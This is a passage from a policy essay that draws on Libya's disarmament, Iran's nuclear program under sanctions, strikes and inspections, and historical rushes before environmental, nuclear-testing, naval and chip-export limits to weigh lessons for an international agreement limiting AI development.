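Libyan officials nonetheless felt cheated and humiliated, writes Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed some of them in 2005 and 2006, in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. The economic recovery they had expected did not come. They also did not get the guarantee of the regime's security they had wanted, although American and British negotiators had signaled that they would sell Libya military equipment. It is still unclear exactly what the negotiators promised.

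In early 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. In March the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and two days later an American-led coalition began bombing his air defenses and armored columns. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013) argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow Gaddafi. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

In a narrow sense, the United States kept its side of the 2003 deal, because the coalition attacked Libya seven years later for a reason other than weapons. Gaddafi would not have cared about the distinction, because according to his son Saif al-Islam, one of his hardest considerations in 2003 was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support an uprising against him.

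Keeping the nuclear program would probably not have saved Gaddafi, because it was nowhere near producing a bomb. But Saif al-Islam and the program's director both estimated that Libya had been five years from one in 2003, which Braut-Hegghammer calls clearly unrealistic. If Libya's leaders believed this estimate, they thought they had given up a weapon that could have been ready by 2008, and foreign governments might well have thought the same.

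### Motive or justification

On March 22, 2011, three days after the bombing of Libya began, a North Korean foreign ministry official said that Libya's disarmament had turned out to be "a mode of aggression". According to the translation in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, the official accused the Americans of using "sweet words" about security and better relations to disarm Libya. The week after a later nuclear test, North Korea's news agency said that the "tragic consequences" for countries that gave up their programs proved North Korea "far-sighted and just", according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*. North Korean officials have since also cited Saddam's fate, and Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iranian officials have made similar statements.

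These statements cannot explain why North Korea wanted the bomb. It already had a plutonium program to freeze in 1994. As Scott Snyder noted in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2011), it rejected the idea of following Libya's example and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, five years before the intervention there. In the months before that test, its foreign ministry was demanding that Washington lift financial sanctions, according to documents listed in the Nautilus Institute's *Supporting Online Material*.

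North Korea feared an American attack even before the invasion of Iraq. In November 2002, months before the invasion, Kim Jong-il sent President Bush a message offering to resume talks if the United States recognized North Korea's sovereignty and promised not to attack. Jentleson and Whytock also note that Washington declared in September 2005 that it had no intention of attacking or invading. North Korea still tested a bomb the next year, perhaps because it did not believe the declaration or because it also wanted the bomb for other reasons.

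A public statement is weak evidence of motive, because a government that had already decided to keep its weapons would have said the same thing. Saddam's 1981 remarks to Jafar are more informative because he made them in private and then spent a great deal of money acting on them. Nobody outside North Korea has comparable records of its leaders' private conversations about Libya.

The comparison came up again in 2018, when President Trump and Kim Jong Un were preparing to meet. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, publicly recommended the "Libya model". Bolton had favored regime change in Libya, and in 2003 the British had persuaded the White House to keep him off the team negotiating with the country. After Bolton's recommendation, North Korea threatened to call off the meeting. Its vice foreign minister called the comparison absurd, because Libya had been at an early stage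 of nuclear development and North Korea already had weapons. Trump said the Libya model was not what he had in mind, and the two leaders met in June.

Libya's fate did not keep North Korea from negotiating, but it gave North Korean diplomats a good argument for refusing to hand over their weapons before they received anything in return. Iran went further and accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death. Libya's example may therefore have led states to demand more in return for a deal without ruling one out.

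## Iran under sanctions, a broken agreement and military strikes

The nuclear limits Iran accepted in 2015 held for less than four years. Its program then grew larger than ever, until Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Iran has faced almost every penalty in the MIRI draft, from trade sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. It also received one large reward, relief from sanctions, but later lost it. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, it has never built a nuclear weapon.

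Few disputed nuclear programs are as well documented as Iran's. For about two decades, IAEA inspectors counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium every few months, so we can see how the program changed after each act of pressure.

### What the inspectors counted

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which enrichment removes. If centrifuges lost no uranium-235, they would have to remove about 810 of the 993 other atoms to reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, which is enough for most power reactors. They would have to remove about 965 to reach 20 percent, 988 to reach 60 percent, and only four more to reach the 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. Uranium at 60 percent is therefore almost bomb material, and a plant much smaller than Iran's main ones could enrich it to 90 percent in weeks.

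In the table, "wider access" means Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared. Stocks are in kilograms of uranium. The June 2025 stock comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and that month's centrifuge count comes from The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*.

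| Date | Sanctions or attacks | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Stock | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | None from the UN; exiles had exposed Natanz in August 2002 | Under 200 | Small tests | Almost none | Basic |
| Early 2006 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Security Council | 164 in the first working group | 3.5% | Almost none | Wider access ends in February |
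| November 2013 | UN sanctions since 2006, oil embargo since 2012 | About 19,000 | 20% | As gas, about 4,800 kg at up to 5% and 130 kg at 20% | Declared sites |
| January 2016 | Relief from most nuclear sanctions | 6,104 | 3.67% | At most 203 kg | Wider access, plus centrifuge workshops |
| May 2019 | American sanctions back since 2018 | Within the 2015 limit | 3.67% | Within the 2015 limit | Same as 2016 |
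| February 2021 | Killing of a leading scientist in November 2020 | Above the 2015 limit | 20% | About 3,000 kg | Wider access ends again |
| May 2021 | Sabotage at Natanz in April | Above the 2015 limit | 60% | About 3,200 kg, with 2 kg at 60% | Declared sites, no workshops |
| June 12, 2025 | Eve of the Israeli attack | About 20,000 at the main sites | 60% | 9,875 kg, with 441 kg at 60% | Declared sites, no workshops |
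| November 2026 | Strikes of June 2025, UN sanctions again since September 2025, war since February 2026 | Few or none at the bombed sites, unknown elsewhere | Unknown | Unknown | Only the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter |

### Two secret sites

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant and underground halls big enough for about 50,000 centrifuges. A month later the United States invaded Iraq. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol.

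Iran ended its organized work on a warhead at about the same time. American intelligence agencies concluded this in 2007 and thought the main reason was international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure. The IAEA similarly found in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterward, but it had no credible signs of any such work after 2009.

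Iran made its concessions in 2003, before the Security Council had imposed any sanctions, so it was responding to penalties it expected and to having been caught. Taiwan had also made its concessions after outsiders found the work. Iran kept the centrifuges, which it could explain as civilian, and gave up the part of the program that had no civilian explanation.

The suspension broke down in 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer as inadequate. Iran restarted enrichment work early in 2006, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

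In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that Western governments knew. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for a bomb.

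Iran told the IAEA that it had built Fordow because of threats to bomb Natanz. But files that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 suggest that Iran's weapons planners already wanted a secret underground plant there before 2003. The threats may explain why Iran continued with Fordow after stopping the warhead work, but they probably don't explain why it first chose to hide a plant.

### Growth under sanctions and the 2015 agreement

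The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed new sanctions. During those years Iran went from 164 centrifuges to thousands. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of them around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000, roughly half of which were running.

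Sanctions became much harsher in 2012. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman that year. In 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president after he campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted, and that November Iran froze the most worrying parts of its nuclear program in return for limited relief.

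The Americans had also given ground. For years they had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but in Oman they signaled that they could accept a small program under close inspection. Iran had long wanted something like this. In March 2005, before any UN sanctions, it had offered the Europeans a program starting with about 3,000 centrifuges, but they refused because they wanted Iran to have none.

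The final agreement, of July 2015, let Iran run more centrifuges than it had proposed to start with in 2005, but with much tighter limits on everything else. Its main terms were:

- Iran could enrich with 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years, and could not enrich at Fordow for 15.
- For 15 years it could not enrich above 3.67 percent or hold more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium.
- It had to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it would make little plutonium.
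- It had to apply the Additional Protocol again and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops.

The American government estimated that Iran had been two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that these limits would extend that time to about a year. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

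The negotiators also included an automatic penalty, known as snapback. If any of the other parties complained that Iran was violating the agreement, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block their return. Iran had no matching penalty to use against a Western government that broke the deal. It could only stop keeping its own commitments, and it had stated in the agreement that it would do so if the sanctions returned.

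### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were still finding that Iran complied with its main limits. The administration wanted a much broader deal in which Iran would also give up all enrichment, limit its missiles and stop supporting armed groups abroad. Iran kept to the 2015 limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. They failed, mostly because their companies would not risk American penalties.

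Iran then began to exceed the limits one at a time:

- **July 2019.** Iran exceeded the cap on its stock and enriched to about 4.5 percent.
- **November 2019.** It resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- **January 2020.** Two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges.
- **January 2021.** It returned to 20 percent under a law that its parliament had passed days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the weapons work before 2003.
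- **February 2021.** It stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops.
- **April 2021.** It announced enrichment to 60 percent, two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel.

Iran's breaches in 2019 were small and easy to undo, and it said it would undo them if it got its sanctions relief back. It had waited a year before the first breach and announced each one, which a government in a hurry to build a bomb would hardly have done. Iran was apparently trying to put pressure on the other side in turn. Bargaining probably also played some part in the move to 60 percent, since talks on reviving the agreement had opened in Vienna less than a week before the explosion. But Iran had no civilian use for that much uranium at 60 percent, and the attack affected at least the timing of the move.

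Criticism from the IAEA's board often had a similar effect. In November 2022 the board censured Iran for not cooperating with inspectors, and Iran responded by starting 60 percent enrichment at Fordow and installing more advanced centrifuges there and at Natanz, according to the Crisis Group. After another censure in November 2024, Iran began feeding uranium already enriched to 20 percent into centrifuges at Fordow, which greatly increased its output of 60 percent uranium. Inspectors warned that without more frequent checks they might not detect enrichment beyond 60 percent in time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA's December 6th Update on Iran*. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew from about 180 kg that autumn to 441 kg the following June.

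The inspectors were already losing track of other parts of the program. The main worry in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) was that Iran could move equipment to undeclared sites unnoticed. Since February 2021, nobody outside Iran has known how many centrifuges it makes. But the inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspection when the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, toured them in November 2024 (IAEA, 2024).

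### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. A year and a half later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States had planned another round of nuclear talks with Iran for June 15. Instead it bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22.

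The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. American officials said it had set the program back about two years, while a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported that Iranian officials have said the damage ended enrichment in the country.

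Iran's highly enriched uranium probably survived the attack. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent when the attack began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check on it since. With further enrichment, it would be enough for about ten bombs. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that 265 to 287 kg was at Isfahan, up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which a few people could move if they could reach them. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

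In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on September 9 on a way to restart inspections, but Britain, France and Germany had already triggered snapback, which they could use only until October. UN sanctions returned on September 28, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the arrangement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution.

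Even so, Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran had let inspectors back into many of the undamaged sites by that November (IAEA, 2025). On February 27, 2026, the agency reported that Iran had still not opened any of the bombed sites, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*. Satellite images showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the inspectors could not tell what it was.

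### War and a short-lived memorandum

The next day, February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. Grossi attended those talks to advise on verification. The inspectors stopped work a second time. This campaign did much less damage to the nuclear program because little was left above ground to hit. The IAEA observed severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor.

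The war also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam. Three months before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies still judged that he had not restarted the weapons program Iran halted in 2003. Nobody outside Iran can be sure that Mojtaba Khamenei, his son and successor, feels bound by the ban.

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and on June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be settled. The two sides would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, and until then Iran would leave its nuclear program as it was. The United States promised to end its naval blockade,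 allow oil sales at once, and lift all sanctions as part of the final deal. It would also help arrange at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran.

Analysts quoted in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) saw a return to the old exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. Trump still threatened force, saying that if Iran did not comply, "we go back to bombing", according to PBS News' *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran*.

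The two sides disagreed about inspections within days. Grossi said they would take place soon. An Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that Iran would discuss access to the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement, and after practical steps to lift sanctions, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran wanted to keep its last source of leverage until it got sanctions relief, which is not surprising given that the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

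The memorandum collapsed over shipping before the nuclear talks had got anywhere. Iran thought the text let it manage traffic through the Strait of Hormuz and perhaps charge tolls there later, but the United States disagreed (Krauss, 2026, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*). About two weeks after the announcement, Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha a few days later (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*), but a new American bombing campaign began on July 7. Trump then reinstated the blockade, and each government accused the other of breaking the deal first (Xinhua, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?*). The 60 days ran out on August 17 with no extension (MercoPress, 2026, *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever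 having opened*).

### The position in November 2026

Iran did not let inspectors into any nuclear facility in the quarter before the IAEA board's September meeting, according to the joint Western statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The board then reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Western governments presented this as a last resort after more than a year of patience. But it is hard to see what the Council could add, since its old sanctions were already back in force and the United States was already at war with Iran.

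In the following quarter, inspectors saw only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Grossi told the board in November (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They still had not entered any of the bombed sites, and the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. Talks were deadlocked, and people were speculating about new strikes.

Iran says it is refusing because the United States sits on the IAEA's board, would see what inspectors learned, and could use that information to choose targets. Iran also pointed to the American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman described. Iran may have other reasons, since it could make the same argument if it were moving the uranium. But the sites in question have already been bombed, so the argument is no longer hypothetical.

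### Did pressure provoke the expansion?

The timing of events from 2019 to 2024 fits this reading best. Iran stayed within the limits for more than three years, exceeded them only after the United States restored sanctions, and took its largest steps soon after killings, sabotage and censures. We also have a better idea than usual of what would have happened otherwise, because Iran was keeping to a cap on its enriched uranium that was due to last until 2031. By June 2025 it had almost 50 times as much as the cap allowed. Iran might have cheated or left the deal for another reason, but the American withdrawal is the strongest candidate so far for a threat that backfired.

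In 2018, the assurance of sanctions relief failed more than the threat of sanctions did. The United States reimposed sanctions even though Iran had complied, so Iran had little left to lose by expanding enrichment. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Iran would have responded to a threat of sanctions for breaking the agreement combined with continued relief for keeping it. That combination seemed to work between 2016 and 2018.

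The growth between 2006 and 2013 is weaker evidence that sanctions caused Iran to expand, although they failed to stop that growth. Iran had designed Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges before anyone outside the country knew about the plant, so it probably would have installed thousands without any sanctions.

### Did pressure bring Iran to the 2015 agreement?

This reading fits 2003, when exposure and fear of harsher consequences led Iran to stop its warhead work and suspend enrichment. It also fits 2012 to 2015, when Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship out most of its uranium only after the oil sanctions had hurt it badly. Iran's 2005 offer suggests that a deal might have been possible earlier, but by 2013 it had far more to give up.

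Harsh sanctions alone were not enough, though. After 2018, Iran's oil exports fell even lower than they had after 2012, yet it made no new deal and expanded its program. The two periods differed in two obvious ways. Europe joined the sanctions in 2012 but opposed them in 2018. In 2013 Washington sought limits that Iran could accept while keeping some enrichment, whereas in 2018 it wanted Iran to give up enrichment and much of its foreign policy. Libya's case suggests that the second difference matters a great deal, but there are too few cases to say how much each contributed.

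The June 2026 memorandum could count in favor of force, since Iran agreed in principle to dilute its uranium after months of bombing and a blockade. But the United States gave up a lot to get that promise, and Iran never carried it out.

### Did the strikes trade knowledge for destruction?

Events since June 2025 fit this reading. Before the strikes, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within weeks, in plants that inspectors visited regularly. Afterward, it had no known working enrichment plant, and inspectors had lost track of its uranium. The Jerusalem Post argues that Iran has more reason to build new sites than to repair the old ones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran could build one.

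The bombing is only partly responsible for what inspectors no longer know. Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to them four years earlier, so nobody can now say how many machines it might have in storage. A few hundred hidden advanced centrifuges could turn the missing uranium into bomb material, but if there are none, the uranium is of little use for a bomb until Iran builds more centrifuges.

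Whether the strikes were worth it depends on what Iran intended in June 2025. If Iran was about to make a bomb, the strikes took away its quickest route. If it was keeping the option open as a bargaining chip, as its behavior since 2019 suggests, the attackers lost a program they could monitor and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. It is too early to tell which is closer to the truth, because a secret program can stay hidden for years, as Saddam's did for most of a decade after the Osirak raid.

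The missing uranium may be the most useful part of the Iran case for an AI agreement. A data center resembles Natanz, a large plant that satellites can find and bombs can destroy. A trained model resembles the uranium cylinders at Isfahan in that it holds the results of work already done, but it is much easier to hide because anyone with access can copy it onto a few drives. Striking the data center during training could prevent the model from being finished, but a later strike would mainly limit how many copies could run, and the attacked state would have little reason to let inspectors look for the remaining copies.

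## Rushes to act before a limit takes effect

Governments would probably negotiate an AI limit in public, which would give developers time to train extra models, and governments time to buy chips, before it took effect. How much this rush matters depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a company would train one very large model a year for the next five years. Governments announce a ban that starts in twelve months, and the company hurries to finish two models by then. The ban still prevents three models, and the rush has only brought the second one forward, though an immediate ban would have prevented all five. The announcement would do more harm than good if governments then dropped the ban, or if fear of it led the company to train models it would otherwise never have wanted.

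### Early logging, drainage and fishing

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the American South. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming it, and damaging its habitat counts as harm. In the 1980s a landowner with a colony had to protect between 60 and 300 acres of pine, which could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber. An owner with no woodpeckers could cut freely, so the safest course was to cut before the trees grew old enough to attract any.

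Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut timber early to avoid the Act's limits. They used surveys of the same 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot. After accounting for the timber's value, age and type, they estimated that an owner with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during those years, compared with 50.9 percent for an owner with 171 colonies nearby. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners cut decades early while most changed nothing.

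Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting removed between 5,100 and 15,100 acres of suitable forest, at most 1.6 percent of the total in the area. Some of that forest would not otherwise have been cut, because certain owners had been keeping old pines for hunting or scenery. But the law also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest that saved.

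The rush seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. The government had roughly halved the required acreage in 1992, and from 1995 it promised owners who protected their existing woodpeckers no further restrictions if more arrived. The timing suggests that a milder rule and a believable promise made cutting less attractive, although other things may have changed too.

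Other rules have had similar effects. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* that publishing a map of protected habitat sped up land development by about a year. When North Carolina proposed stricter wetland rules in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year, according to Lueck and Michael. The Wire Science reported that in 1994, the year before a trade ban took effect, traders legally sold about 2,800 Kleinmann's tortoises, equal to half the estimated number of adults.

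A larger claim about fishing is in dispute. In 2015 the Pacific nation of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to commercial fishing. McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite data on fishing boats to compare the protected area with the waters around Kiribati's other islands. Fishing in the two areas followed the same trend until news of a possible closure appeared in September 2013. Fishing effort in the protected area then rose by 130 percent. Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues replied that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had increased fishing across the region. The comparison with nearby waters should remove any effect that was the same in both areas, but El Niño moves tuna around, so it may have affected them differently. Even if McDermott and colleagues are right, the closure had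 prevented enough fishing to make up for the rush within a year and a half, by the middle of 2016.

### The green paradox

Economists use the term "green paradox" for the possibility that a future climate law raises emissions now. An oil producer that expects to sell less in twenty years has a reason to sell more today. The extra supply lowers the price, and people burn more oil.

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions, but Congress debated it in 2009 and 2010 and never enacted it. In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) compared daily changes in a prediction market's odds that the bill would pass with changes in oil futures prices. Prices fell when the odds rose. From this, they estimated that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2 to 4 percent.

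Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found a much smaller effect for coal. Coal prices rose when the Senate's effort collapsed in April 2010, which suggests that the prospect of a law had been holding them down. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before then, about 0.2 percent of annual U.S. emissions. An earlier draft, Lemoine (2013), concluded that the bill would still have reduced total emissions if it had passed, but it failed, so no later cuts offset the early emissions.

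Both studies infer extra burning from prices, but lower prices do not always lead to it. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, studied American power plants between 1990, when limits on sulfur pollution were announced, and 1995, when they took effect. Coal became cheaper, but the plants did not burn more of the high-sulfur coal that the limits would penalize. The evidence for a green paradox is therefore good for the fall in prices but mixed for the extra burning.

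### Nuclear tests before four limits

Governments have also rushed. The table shows nuclear tests in the years around four limits, from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Others | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 | |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 | Moratorium from the end of October |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
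| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 | Soviet Union resumes in September |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 | |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 | Ban on tests above ground |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 | |
| 1973 | 24 | 17 | 7 | 48 | |
| 1974 | 22 | 21 | 12 | 55 | Treaty signed to limit size |
| 1975 | 22 | 19 | 3 | 44 | |
| 1976 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 51 | Size limit starts in March |
| 1994 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
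| 1995 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | |
| 1996 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Comprehensive ban signed |
| 1997 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The clearest rush came in 1958. As a moratorium became more likely, the American weapons laboratories asked for an unprecedented number of tests, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II*. President Dwight Eisenhower withheld approval for an autumn test series because he did not want to endanger the disarmament talks. On August 22 he announced that American testing would stop at the end of October, and within days he approved the series. The laboratories carried out 37 tests between September 12 and October 30, almost half the American total for the year. Another bomb was hanging from a balloon over Nevada on the last night, but crews lowered and disarmed it after midnight.

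Eighteen of the 37 tests in Operation Hardtack II were safety tests, to check that a bomb would not explode by accident. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the busy year partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. While it lasted, the moratorium more than offset the burst, with 119 tests from 1958 to 1960, about 40 a year, compared with 55 in 1957. But no binding treaty backed it, and testing soared after the Soviet Union resumed.

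The record 178 tests in 1962 came between that resumption and an expected ban on tests above ground, so it is hard to say how many were rushed to beat the ban. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the treaty's text in July 1963, their governments signed it on August 5, and it took effect in October. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* counts 117 tests in the atmosphere or under water in 1962 and four in 1963. Testing continued underground, where the treaty allowed it.

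The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave countries much more time to act before its limit took effect. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, from March 31, 1976. Both countries rushed to hold large tests before then, though the yearly totals don't show it because the treaty limited the size of tests and not their number. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev 2007) cites a count of seven American tests above 150 kilotons in the five years from 1969 to 1973. The United States held at least six between January 3 and March 17, 1976. The largest Soviet test of 1975 was about 1.3 megatons, more than eight times the coming limit.

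Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the Soviet side, writes that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s and had much less need for large tests. They carried out these tests before the limit took effect even though they could manage without them afterwards. An agreement that limited the size of AI training runs could produce the same pattern, with a normal number of runs but several enormous ones just before the deadline.

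France and China were still testing nuclear weapons as negotiators finished the comprehensive test ban in the mid-1990s. France had paused in 1992, but in June 1995 its president announced a new series. It held five tests that year and one in January 1996, then signed the ban that September. These six tests were extra if France would otherwise have kept to its pause, though they were fewer than it had held in any single year of the 1980s. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996, close to its usual pace, so its numbers do not show a rush. Neither country has announced a test since 1996.

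### The battleships nobody rushed to build

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships and stop building new ones for ten years. About half of the American ships on the list were still under construction. The powers signed a treaty in February 1922 that kept most of this plan. The US Navy suspended work on its unfinished ships within days, although the treaty did not enter into force until August 1923.

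Japan rushed one battleship, the *Mutsu*, into service in October 1921, three weeks before the conference, and then argued that it could not scrap a finished ship. American and British officials doubted that the ship was finished, but they let Japan keep it. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. These four were few compared with the ships the treaty stopped.

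Rushing was difficult because battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch. All three governments also wanted to save money. Like a battleship, a new AI data center takes a long time to build, and satellites can see it. A training run is more like a nuclear test. A company that already owns the chips can start a training run quickly, and outsiders may not know how large it is.

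### Chip purchases before American controls

American controls on selling advanced chips to China began in October 2022 and became stricter in each of the next three years. After the first round, Chinese buyers had good reason to expect more controls.

- **AI chips, 2023.** In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, with $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. In October Washington announced a ban on these chips with 30 days' notice, then told Nvidia a few days later that it applied at once.
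- **Chipmaking machines, 2023.** The Dutch government announced export rules in June that took effect in September. China's share of machine sales at ASML rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders.
- **Memory, 2024.** Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in order to work quickly. Chinese buyers accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of the year. Washington restricted sales that December.
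- **AI chips, 2025.** *The Information* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, in the first three months of 2025. In April Washington began requiring a license for it. Nvidia said it had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

Some of these orders went unfilled because the controls took effect suddenly in 2023 and 2025. Demand for AI chips was also growing everywhere, so Chinese companies would have bought many of these chips without any threat of controls. Without the controls themselves, they would probably have bought more chips, and better ones. The stockpiling therefore weakened the controls' effect without reversing it. It probably mattered most for memory, because Chinese companies could not yet make enough of their own and could use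 stored memory in Chinese AI chips for years.

### Ways to make a rush pointless

Negotiators can remove the reward for rushing by basing limits on a year that has already passed. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, froze each industrial country's production and use of the main ones at 1986 levels. A company that raised its output in 1988 did not get a larger allowance, although it could still stockpile what it made.

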